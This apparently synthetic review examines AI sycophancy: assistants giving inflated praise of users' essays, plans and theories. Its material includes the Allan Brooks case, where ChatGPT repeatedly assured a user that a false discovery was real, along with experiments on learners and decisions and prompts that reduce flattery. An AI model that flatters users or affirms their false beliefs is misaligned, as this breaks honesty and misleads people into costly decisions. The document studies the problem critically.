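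Feedback sycophancy is hard to detect in logs. People who write "I wrote this" may share different kinds of work from people who don't, and may be more nervous about it, so the phrase might not be the reason if they receive warmer feedback. A developer could run a paired test on real messages, with permission, by deleting the phrase, having the model answer again and comparing the two responses.

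### People who believed they had made a discovery

A user may rearrange his life around a theory that an assistant has overrated, which is more serious than a student losing a few marks on an overrated essay. The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, whom Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman wrote about in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Over three weeks that May, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical idea. ChatGPT told him that he had invented an important new framework, and later that it could break widely used encryption.

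Brooks had no advanced training in mathematics, and he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real. It kept assuring him that it was. He learned otherwise after he described the work to Google's Gemini, which told him that the chance of it being real was extremely low. This happened after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so restoring the earlier version hadn't removed the problem.

Hill and Freedman, who had the whole transcript, gave parts of it to Gemini and Claude to continue, and both answered much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's better answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was a better judge. A long run of enthusiastic messages may lead a model to respond with more enthusiasm, while a short description in a new conversation lets it respond without that influence. Asking the same assistant "Are you sure?" late in such a conversation, even repeatedly, is a poor check.

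Adler later ran automatic classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. The discovery wasn't real, so the praise was inflated.

The Brooks case proves that an assistant can give a user false praise for weeks, even when the user repeatedly asks for the truth. It doesn't show how common this is, or whether Brooks would have reached the same belief without the praise. ChatGPT also gave him technical claims and apparent results, which may have persuaded him more than the praise did.

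Newer models may still have a milder version of the same weakness. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on biology problems. Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and reported that, like earlier models, it overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work.

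That finding doesn't establish that Mythos flatters people, because it may overrate its own suggestions just as much. Mythos could still mislead someone who asks whether their small change to a known method is new. The experts in the exercise could check the answer against their own knowledge of the field, but someone in Brooks's position would need an expert or another source.

### Counting cases and grading one's own model

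Cases like these reach the public because they are extreme. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had asked for one opinion on their work each week. If one reply in a million had been absurdly flattering, there would have been 500 such replies a week, enough to fill a Reddit forum. If the rate had been one in a thousand, there would have been 500,000, but the few that became famous might have looked much the same at either rate. Ordinary overpraise is also unlikely to appear among the public cases, because hardly anyone posts a screenshot of a reply that rated their work a 7 when it deserved a 5.

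Even with a random sample of conversations, researchers would still have to judge how much praise the work deserved. That can be difficult because a business plan may contain figures that nobody else can check, and a user may share only one chapter of a novel. In their headline results, the developers do not describe any comparison with an independent standard. Without one, a fall in flattering language could mean that the model has become more accurate, or only that it gives the same inflated verdict in plainer words.

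Developers have the best access to real conversations, but they also choose which tests to run, which model does the grading and which results go in the summary. This is a good reason to give their admissions more weight than their claims of progress. OpenAI had little to gain from describing its failure in April 2025, and Anthropic could have left the increase in wet-blanket responses out of its summary. Claims such as "markedly improved" and "reduced sycophancy" are what a company would like to report. They may well be true, but outsiders can check them only if the developer publishes the prompts, the grading instructions and enough of the answers for others to grade.

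## Experiments on learners: effort, self-assessment and revision

Inflated praise harms someone trying to improve only if several things happen in turn. If an assistant gives a 7 to an essay worth 5, the student has to believe the mark, revise or practise less than she would have after an accurate one, and write worse later because of the missed work. Any of these steps can fail. She may distrust the 7, or believe it and keep revising because she wants an 8. She may hand in the weak essay and learn from her teacher what was wrong with it.

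Psychologists studied praise from people long before AI feedback existed. Their experiments are a large part of the reason to expect harm from inflated AI praise, but the conditions they tested only partly match AI feedback.

### Praise for ability and praise for effort

*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six experiments with American fifth graders, aged about 10 or 11. In the first, 128 children had four minutes to work on ten visual pattern puzzles. The experimenter told every child that they had done very well, then added a remark about ability, a remark about effort, or nothing. The children then tried a much harder set, and the experimenter told them they had done "a lot worse". The third set was as easy as the first.

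| What the experimenter added | Preferred learning to looking good | Wish to take the puzzles home (1 to 6) | Change in puzzles solved, first set to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You must be smart at these problems" | 33% | 3.25 | −0.92 |
| Nothing | about half | 4.30 | +0.13 |
| "You must have worked hard at these problems" | 92% | 4.53 | +1.21 |

The ability group finished 2.1 puzzles behind the effort group, a gap of about 1.35 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for one sentence. It also did about 0.7 standard deviations worse than the group that heard no added remark.

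Much of the damage appeared only after the failure. In a second experiment, 51 children heard the same remarks but never got the hard puzzles. Those told they were smart enjoyed the task and wanted to continue about as much as the others, although they already preferred problems that would make them look good. An assistant that praises every draft might likewise do no visible harm until a teacher or an editor rejects one.

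Mueller and Dweck found similar patterns in their later experiments, though in the sixth, which had 16 children per group, the difference in how much the children wanted to continue was not statistically significant. The same researchers ran all of these experiments, so they are not independent replications. Progress Focused's blog post *Mueller & Dweck (1998) Classic Study* (2020) defends the work but concedes that some of the later criticism was largely justified.

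This famous experiment also provides limited evidence about inflated praise. The experimenter told every child that they had solved at least 80% of the puzzles they tried. On average, the children had tried 7.9 and solved 5.2, or about two thirds, so all three groups heard an inflated score. The groups differed only in how the experimenter explained the success, so the results can't show whether an inflated score does more harm than an accurate one.

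The ability remark is also unlike most praise from assistants. The models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested mostly praised what the user had produced. The experimenter gave the same kind of praise to the group that heard no added remark, and that group's scores hardly changed.

### When praise helps

Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, reviewed three decades of research and concluded that praise can raise motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged. They focused mainly on *intrinsic motivation*, the willingness to do something because it is enjoyable. They argue that praise is most likely to help when it seems sincere, credits causes the learner can control, leaves the learner feeling independent and capable, relies little on comparison with others, and sets standards within reach.

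Experiments have found mixed effects of praise on learners' interest and effort. In one experiment, undergraduates who received positive comments on a puzzle task spent longer on it than those who received neutral ones. In another, children praised in a somewhat controlling manner for word-search puzzles were later less interested in them than children who heard nothing. A review that combined many experiments found that praise increased reported interest among both children and college students, but only the college students spent more time on the task when free to choose.

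Henderlong and Lepper also describe an experiment by Meyer and colleagues that suggests how generous praise can backfire. Two adults took an ability test, then both solved a related task correctly in front of two "teachers", who praised only one of them. The praised person typically concluded that they had done badly on the test, presumably because people don't give special praise for a success they expected. Young children tend to think instead that the praised person is more able. Henderlong and Lepper doubt that the result carries over to ordinary classrooms, since two learners rarely perform identically and then hear such different comments. It may carry over even less well to a private conversation with an AI assistant, where the student has nobody to compare herself with.

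Research on human tutors found that the least effective ones gave the most effusive praise. This was a correlation, and tutors may praise struggling pupils more to keep them going.

Sincerity is the condition most relevant to inflated praise, and in 2002 it was among the least tested. Henderlong and Lepper found no good data comparing true praise with false praise, so their discussion of sincerity is mostly theoretical. They suspected that an experiment comparing the two would be harder to run than it looks.

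### Separating praise from correction

In experiments with AI feedback, comments that contain more praise often contain less criticism. If learners who receive them do worse, the cause may be the missing criticism rather than the praise.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) studied 321 Japanese high-school students in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*. The students answered seven multiple-choice biology questions and received feedback that GPT-5 had written in advance in six styles. Feedback in the plain style indicated whether the answer was right and explained the gap in the student's reasoning. The positive style added encouragement and praise for whatever was partly correct.

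Students who got plain feedback after a wrong answer corrected themselves on the next attempt 64.2% of the time, the highest rate among the six feedback styles. Students who got positive feedback did significantly worse. But more than half of the positive comments gave no concrete guidance about what to change, so the lower rate may reflect the missing guidance more than any effect of praise.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students with little machine learning experience look for planted errors in two programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the researchers tried to give both a similar tone. With the endorsing chatbot, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and got worse results. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with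 it, compared with 3% for the correcting one.

The correcting chatbot's example reply begins "Great idea" and then points out the mistake. Evidently, a compliment doesn't have to prevent learning when a correction comes with it. However, the study measured agreement with mistaken beliefs and had no version without the compliments.

The experiment that comes closest to holding the corrections fixed is by Yang, Uhde and colleagues (*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, 2025). They asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job in social media marketing. Three days later, each person received a deliberately harsh critique written by GPT-4 and revised the letter. Some critiques ended with an AI-written summary that reframed the same criticisms positively. Each person also received a randomly assigned high or low overall score.

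The positive summary made people more willing to accept the critique and left them feeling more competent, but it didn't significantly change how much they revised. People given low scores put significantly more effort into revising than people given high ones, although the scores were unrelated to the quality of their letters.

A random high score on a weak letter is an unusually clean case of inflated praise, because the list of faults stays the same. The result supports the worry that generous verdicts make people work less. However, everyone received a score, so the low scores may have made people work harder while the high ones had no effect. The study also measured effort on one letter, not whether anyone became a better writer. And the critique was much harsher than the comments most assistants give, so even people with high scores could see plenty to fix.

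Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested conditions closer to everyday use. They had 198 people each write two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then ask an assistant for feedback and revise. The assistant always used the same model, but it was told to be objective, gently agreeable or strongly agreeable, or was given no instruction about its manner. It could comment on the emails but not rewrite them.

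The objective assistant led people to add more text than the gently agreeable one did. A separate language model graded the final emails, which were complaints to a shop, without being told which assistant had helped. Its grades showed no significant difference in quality, but with roughly 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. The instructions changed both how much the assistant criticised and how it sounded, so people may have written more simply because they received more criticism.

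None of these trials varies how much an assistant praises a learner's work while keeping its corrections the same, and then tests the learner without the assistant. Such an experiment would show most directly whether inflated praise harms learning.

### Progress after the AI has gone

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a trial with 354 students in an economics course. Some received comments from teaching assistants working alone, and others from teaching assistants who could use or ignore an AI's suggestions. The second group wrote better revisions, and the gains were larger where the teaching assistants had adopted more suggestions. These gains don't prove that the students learned anything, because they were revising essays that had just been commented on and may just have followed instructions.

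Chen and colleagues summarise four randomised trials that also measured outcomes on new work or after the AI feedback stopped. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups, in standard deviations.

| Learners | What the trial compared | While they had the feedback | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 pupils writing essays in English as a foreign language | GPT-3.5 comments, or only an instruction to revise | Better revisions (*d* = 0.19) | No significant gain on a new essay (*d* = 0.13) |
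| 257 beginners in programming | GPT-4 explanations of error messages, or the messages alone | Higher scores and less time stuck | Almost all the benefits disappeared |
| 248 students in a programming course | GPT-4o explanations of error messages, or standard feedback | 81% found it very or extremely useful | Similar test scores, but faster work (27 minutes against 33) |
| 269 trainee teachers assessing a pupil's case | GPT-4 comments on their own answer, or a fixed expert text | Rated the GPT-4 comments more useful | Better reasons on a new case, but no more correct decisions |

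The lasting effects in these trials are mostly small or absent, even though the trials compared whole packages of AI feedback with something simpler. Changing only the praise would probably have an even smaller effect. A trial would need about 930 learners in each group, roughly four times as many as the essay trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.13. A small study that finds no harm from inflated praise would therefore be weak evidence that it is harmless. The trials also covered limited periods, and the effects of flattery could build up over years of schoolwork.

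Learners' opinions of feedback are a poor substitute for such tests. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) reports that students found AI feedback clearer and more motivating than educators' feedback but learned about the same amount. In the biology study, students liked feedback with step-by-step revision advice but corrected fewer answers after it than after plain feedback.

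### Whether learners believe it and stop

The evidence is mixed on whether learners believe inflated praise. The biology students' odds of calling feedback trustworthy were 42% lower for the positive style than for the plain one. But they rated feedback on both right and wrong answers, so the ratings don't show whether they could tell deserved praise from undeserved. In the debugging study, 71% of the students noticed no difference between the chatbot that endorsed their mistakes and the one that corrected them. Learners may find it hard to spot misplaced approval when they don't yet know about the error, which is often the case with an inflated essay mark.

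AI praise may affect people even if they don't believe it. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise from computers influenced people's feelings and judgements even when they recognised it as insincere. They also cite evidence that people don't usually suspect a strategic motive behind AI praise, which would remove one common reason for discounting it.

The most direct measure would be learners' opinions of their own work. A researcher could ask students to predict their teacher's mark before and after getting the assistant's feedback, and see whether inflated praise moves the prediction further from the real mark. The trials above instead measured things like trust, usefulness and a general sense of competence, which can all rise without a student misjudging a particular essay.

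These studies also provide little evidence about when people choose to stop working, because their designs largely ruled it out. The biology students had to continue until they reached the right answer. Naveed and Fain required at least two rounds of feedback on each email, and Yang and colleagues told people to revise. Outside an experiment, a student who gets a 7 can simply stop. The studies could therefore underestimate the harm, since they measured how people revise when told to.

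### Discouraged learners stop too

An accurate verdict can also make a learner give up, if it convinces her that she will never be any good. *The Future of Feedback* (2026) mentions a study in which negative feedback made students feel threatened and less confident in their ability, and they didn't use it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people randomly assigned high scores later performed better than people assigned low ones. This seems to conflict with their own result. Perhaps a low score is more useful when it comes with a list of things to fix, as it did for the cover letters, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

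Feeling better about the work can also have some value. In the essay trial, pupils who received AI comments were more motivated to do future writing tasks than those who were only told to revise (*d* = 0.36). The comments contained advice as well as any praise, so it is unclear which motivated the pupils.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and found that the model wrote "Good work" on answers that weren't correct. The paper notes that this praise could encourage students but could also distract them from the advice that follows. In one study it cites, students rated comments about themselves as the least useful kind of feedback, while students in another still wanted praise to keep them motivated.

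Encouragement needn't include praise, which removes part of this conflict. An assistant can tell a student "You can do it!" and still give her essay a 5. Teachers can also hold a student to a strict standard while assuring her that she can meet it.

Some beginners will still give up when they see a low mark, however kindly the assistant words it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of them submit essays that deserve a 3. If the assistant marks the essays accurately, 40 beginners quit and the other 60 improve by 2 points each, for a total of 120 points. If it inflates the mark to 7, only 10 quit, but the other 90 see little to fix and improve by half a point each, for a total of 45. Here the accurate mark leads to much more improvement. If it made 80 people quit, the total would fall to 40, slightly less than with the inflated mark.

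The answer therefore depends on how many people quit and how much the others still improve. The trial with 257 programming beginners came closest to measuring persistence. It recorded when students took breaks or kept trying without progress, and both were less common with AI feedback. But it compared AI feedback with no AI feedback, rather than accurate verdicts with inflated ones, so it can't show whether flattery would have kept more students working.

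## Experiments on decisions: confidence, trust and acting on a plan

A founder who shows an assistant her business plan usually wants to know whether to go ahead with it. Praise can help her decide only if the assistant praises good plans more often than poor ones.

### What praise is worth

Suppose she gives her plan a 20% chance of being good, and the assistant praises 95% of good plans and 80% of poor ones. Out of 100 plans like hers, 20 are good and 80 are poor. The assistant praises 19 of the good plans and 64 of the poor ones. Since 19 of the 83 praised plans are good, praise should raise her estimate only from 20% to about 23%.

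Now suppose she wrongly thinks the assistant praises only 20% of poor plans. She would then expect praise for 19 good plans and 16 poor ones, and would put her chances at 54%, even though the assistant's reply is the same.

That mistake can be expensive. Suppose the plan costs $10,000 to launch and brings in $30,000 if it is good and nothing if it is poor, so launching makes sense only if the chance of success is above one in three. She would not launch at 20%, and she still should not at 23%. Believing the chance is 54%, she launches and expects to gain about $6,300 on average, but at 23% she should expect to lose about $3,100. If 100 such founders made the same mistake, 83 would launch and lose $260,000 in total. If the assistant were as selective as they believed, 35 would launch and gain $220,000 in total.

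The percentages are invented, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise follows merit only loosely, so the lenient assistant is the more realistic of the two. Its rare criticism is more informative than its praise. It criticises 1 good plan and 16 poor ones, so a founder who hears criticism should lower her estimate of the chance that her plan is good from 20% to 6%.

Asking again can make her more overconfident. If she gets praise in a second conversation and counts it as fresh evidence from a selective judge, her estimate rises to 85%. But if the assistant would always have given her plan the same verdict, the correct estimate is still 23%.

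### Evidence that follows the user's belief

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths explain more generally how someone can reason correctly and still become sure of something false. Their imaginary user starts with some evidence, considers several hypotheses and tells a chatbot one of them. An unbiased chatbot would respond with examples drawn from the real world, and over many exchanges the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot responds with examples drawn as if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

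The model assumes that users state each hypothesis as often as their evidence makes it probable. Let *h* be a hypothesis, *d*₀ the evidence a user starts with and *d*₁ the chatbot's example. Averaged over many such users,

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

On average, then, the chatbot's example doesn't change how strongly users believe each hypothesis, because examples turn up exactly as often as users would have predicted from their own beliefs.

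But individual users do change their minds. Imagine 100 people who each give a claim a 20% chance of being true. In the model, 20 of them tell the chatbot the claim is true and 80 tell it the claim is false, and the chatbot keeps giving each person examples that fit what they said. Eventually the 20 are certain that the claim is true and the 80 are certain that it is false. The average belief is still 20%, whether or not the claim is true.

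This requires only a mistaken belief about where the examples come from, not vanity or wishful thinking. The model also applies to pessimists. A founder who says she doubts her plan would receive reasons to doubt it, much as Claude 2 attacked a sound argument about sunlight when the user disliked it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it seems to confirm the guess without testing it.

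| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as those using the one told to confirm their guesses, and they became slightly more confident. Random sequences led to about five times as many discoveries.

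The comparison with random sequences was exploratory, though the difference was large. A planned comparison of sequences that fitted the guess with sequences that contradicted it found no statistically significant difference in discovery. More people dropped out before the last confidence rating when they saw random sequences (16%) than when they saw confirming ones (2%), which makes the confidence figures a little less reliable.

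A fifth chatbot had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, a higher share than with the default chatbot. People therefore seem to have been held back by rarely seeing an example that could prove them wrong, rather than by compliments. The founder would be in a similar position if a review listed five strengths of her plan but omitted that two competitors already sell the same thing.

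People had no other way to learn the puzzle's rule, and little depended on their answer. A founder, by contrast, can talk to customers, though praise may persuade her that she doesn't need to. The puzzle is also far simpler than the theory Allan Brooks spent three weeks discussing with ChatGPT.

### When a sycophantic adviser still helps

The most hopeful evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money between savings and an investment fund, forecasting a company's earnings, and choosing how much stock to produce when demand is uncertain. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning, and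 the rest with nobody.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to flatter in all 30 tasks. Yet people moved away from their first inclination after chatting with it. Without a chat, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen.

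With the extra instruction, 77% of the considerations supported people's original leaning, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore affected decisions by removing a benefit. The more sycophantic chatbot didn't push people significantly further in their original direction than they would have gone alone.

This can be reconciled with the number puzzle, where a confirming sequence contained no opposing reasons. Even when supporting reasons make up 62% of what a chatbot says, opposing reasons make up the other 38%, and a person is more likely to have overlooked those. Of the three conversation features that Conlon and Schwardmann compared, the share of supporting arguments best predicted people's choices and flattery predicted them least, although the experiment didn't vary the three separately.

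If the same is true of business plans, a reply that opens with "What a brilliant idea" and then names the two competitors could be more useful than a sober reply that leaves them out. But the participants in this experiment weren't judging their own work. They had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, and the chats lasted about three minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity or ego is involved, and a founder who has spent a year on her plan fits that description.

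### Confidence without accuracy

Higher confidence isn't a problem if decisions improve by as much. On the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot in the same experiment reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but reduced errors by less, though the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. Its users seem to have been surer of somewhat worse answers than the ordinary chatbot's users, as one would expect from inflated praise.

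Other experiments have looked at people's opinions. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Afterwards, participants also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average. Conlon and Schwardmann add that, on the political issues in that work, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes, while those instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes shifted them. The inflated self-ratings are the closest of these results to inflated praise, but they concern people's general opinion of themselves, and a founder could think more highly of her intelligence without changing her view of her plan.

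Naveed and Fain, who ran the email trial described earlier, also had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. The average change in confidence didn't differ significantly, and the difference in how often confidence fell became statistically uncertain once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Because the policy questions had no right answer, a loss of confidence wasn't necessarily an improvement.

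### Experiments on personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. The experiments were about personal disputes rather than people's own work. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

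| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People who got the approving reply rated it higher in quality than people who got the disapproving reply rated theirs. In the real conflicts, those who got approval also trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

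The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore be due to disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. This matters most for the real conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that one version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified, whatever the user had done, so the disapproving version was wrong about participants who had behaved well.

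The first experiment also varied the tone. Some participants read the more neutral original replies, and others read versions that GPT-4o had rewritten with the same content in the casual manner of a close friend. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, though it had some influence on how moral they thought the chatbot was. The experiment could have missed a small effect on their judgement, but not one close to the size of the verdict's effect, which moved ratings of being in the right by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. Making an assistant sound less friendly is therefore unlikely to correct its users' judgements if its verdict stays the same.

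The paper is best known for the claim that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That figure comes from a separate comparison of 11 models and appears to be in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline, 48 on average. The models therefore endorsed about 87% of the actions if the differences are percentage points, but only about 58% if they are relative increases. Percentage points seem more likely because the chart shows the models' 51% on Reddit disputes as the same kind of difference, and the human baseline there was zero, which makes a relative increase undefined. The baseline was zero because the researchers had picked posts where the verdict went against the writer.

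The headline figure is also close to the average of the results for the three sets of messages, which were 48, 51 and 47. The 47 is the rate at which models endorsed harmful actions, and the chart gives no human rate for comparison. The researchers never state the unit, but the figures are probably percentage points, because the zero baseline makes it hard to read them any other way.

These effects probably run in the same direction for feedback on work, so someone who hears that her plan is sound should feel surer of it than someone who hears that it isn't. But the effects may differ in size. People have strong reasons to believe they behaved well in a quarrel, and because apologising is unpleasant, they may already want the excuse that approval gives them. A founder may be just as attached to her plan, but she could lose money if the praise is wrong. Customers will also eventually test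 her plan, whereas someone in a quarrel may never get a second opinion.

### Whether flattery earns trust

In the founder's calculation, the loss came from trusting praise that was hardly selective. Flattery would do little harm if people saw through it, but *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) gave an early reason to doubt that they do. Fogg and Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer that praised some of them. Those who knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance still felt better, and thought they had done better, than people who received plain feedback.

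People can feel better without trusting the computer's judgement, and later studies of trust disagree. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had people answer factual questions with either a deliberately sycophantic version of ChatGPT or the standard one, then let them choose whether to keep using it. People trusted the sycophantic version less, as shown by both what they said and what they chose. The models are now old, but the result makes sense for questions whose answers people could check.

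Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) separated compliments from agreement in an experiment with 224 people. Agreeing with the user's opinions made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust. Obvious flattery may therefore make people a little more suspicious, and so less easily misled, than a calm "This plan is sound."

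Naveed and Fain found that people trusted the objective assistant less than the ordinary one, rating them 3.73 and 4.26 respectively on a five-point scale. In separate tests on the same model, adding "I wrote" to a request made the ordinary assistant's feedback more positive in 79.5% of comparisons, against 64.4% for the objective one (excluding ties). People therefore placed more trust in the assistant whose feedback depended more on who had written the text. However, they were discussing policies when they gave their ratings and hadn't seen these tests.

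Making the ordinary assistant more sycophantic did not make it more popular in that study. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. So people may prefer an agreeable assistant to one that contradicts them, but not want more agreement than current assistants already provide.

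In one of the experiments on quarrels, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its verdict influenced them just as much. Participants also often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. According to the 2025 preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often whichever version of the chatbot they had used. The founder makes a similar mistake when she takes an assistant that praises nearly everything for one that praises selectively.

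### Advice to people running a business

None of these experiments followed anyone who put money into a plan after an assistant praised it, but field trials with business owners come closer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser built on GPT-4. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did better with it, and those who had been struggling did worse.

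Inflated praise could help explain the losses, if struggling owners had weaker ideas and the adviser encouraged them anyway. This is only a guess, because the trial randomised access to the adviser, not how much praise it gave. The struggling owners may equally have received poor advice, or sound advice they couldn't afford to carry out.

The MIT research on numerical and verbal sycophancy may distinguish between some of these possibilities. According to LaMontagne, the researchers plan to ask people how confident they are at the start, then vary both kinds of sycophancy in the AI's answers. They will measure how much people rely on the answers and whether their decisions improve. The group suspects that the best level of sycophancy differs between people. It suggests that a nervous new employee might use good advice more readily if it came with reassurance, while an experienced manager might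 trust it more without any.

The useful version of such a trial for founders would change only the overall verdict in each review and keep the list of problems the same. Researchers could then record how much money each founder commits over the following months, and whether those who received the warmer verdict spend more on plans that independent judges had rated poor.

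## Prompts and procedures that reduce inflated praise

A student can change her prompts, though she can't retrain the assistant, and the company behind it can change the system prompt. Asking for brutal honesty usually lowers the marks the assistant gives.

### Why "be brutally honest" is a cue

"Be brutally honest" tells the assistant what kind of answer the user wants, as "I really like this" does, but adds no information about the essay. An assistant that adjusts its verdict to suit the user can also adjust it downwards. For example, a request for brutal criticism led Balani and Panda's model to cast doubt on a real effect.

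Suppose the student has one draft worth 5 out of 10 and another worth 8. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Draft | Worth | Default | "Be brutal" | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Stronger | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Gap between them | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each brutal score is the default score minus 4. This raises the average error from 1 point to 3, and the gap between the drafts is still too small. If she needs a 6 to hand in a draft, both drafts qualify under the default scores, neither qualifies under the brutal scores, and only the stronger one qualifies under the rubric scores.

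A proper test would need many drafts, each marked by several independent graders. The same assistant would mark every draft several times under each instruction, in a new conversation each time. Researchers would then check how far its scores were from the graders' marks and whether better drafts scored higher. They should also compare "be brutal" with subtracting a fixed number of points from the default scores. If the instruction does no better than subtraction, it has only made the scores harsher. To see whether the criticism had improved, researchers would count the real and invented faults in each comment.

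*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports part of such a test. Five models reviewed rewritten versions of 120 conference papers under standard and strict instructions. The strict instructions lowered the average score from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower. The papers' ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the correlation can't show whether the changes in order were improvements. The strict reviewers still responded to rhetoric. Rewriting a paper to emphasise its existing evidence raised its score by an average of 0.20 points under the standard instructions and 0.38 under the strict ones, though the effect of strictness varied between reviewers.

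*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports a similar shift. The model normally gave most papers an 8, but when told to be a tougher reviewer it gave about 73% of them a 6. Because so many papers get that score, an author learns little more from a 6 than from the usual 8.

Harsh and lenient AI judges can also be about equally good at telling strong essays from weak ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 AI judges on 2,377 essays in two languages. On one exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' severity differed by as much as 219 points, but their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A student could learn to subtract points from a lenient judge's marks, but she might have to work out a new correction after an update, because severity shifted by up to 133 points between model versions.

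### Telling the assistant not to flatter

An instruction to be objective, or not to be sycophantic, does not specify a verdict. Some evidence suggests that it helps with feedback on work. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant reacted less to the words "I wrote" than their ordinary one did. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that instructions against sycophancy made feedback from two small open models less positive for maths solutions, arguments and poems.

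Their more detailed results are for factual questions. The table shows how often each model gave in to a user who favoured a wrong answer or doubted a right one, under two versions of the instruction that the researchers call "reflective" and "assertive".

| Model and user's approach | No instruction | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, user states a view | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
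| Llama 3.1 8B, user argues for an answer | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, user states a view | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, user argues for an answer | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |

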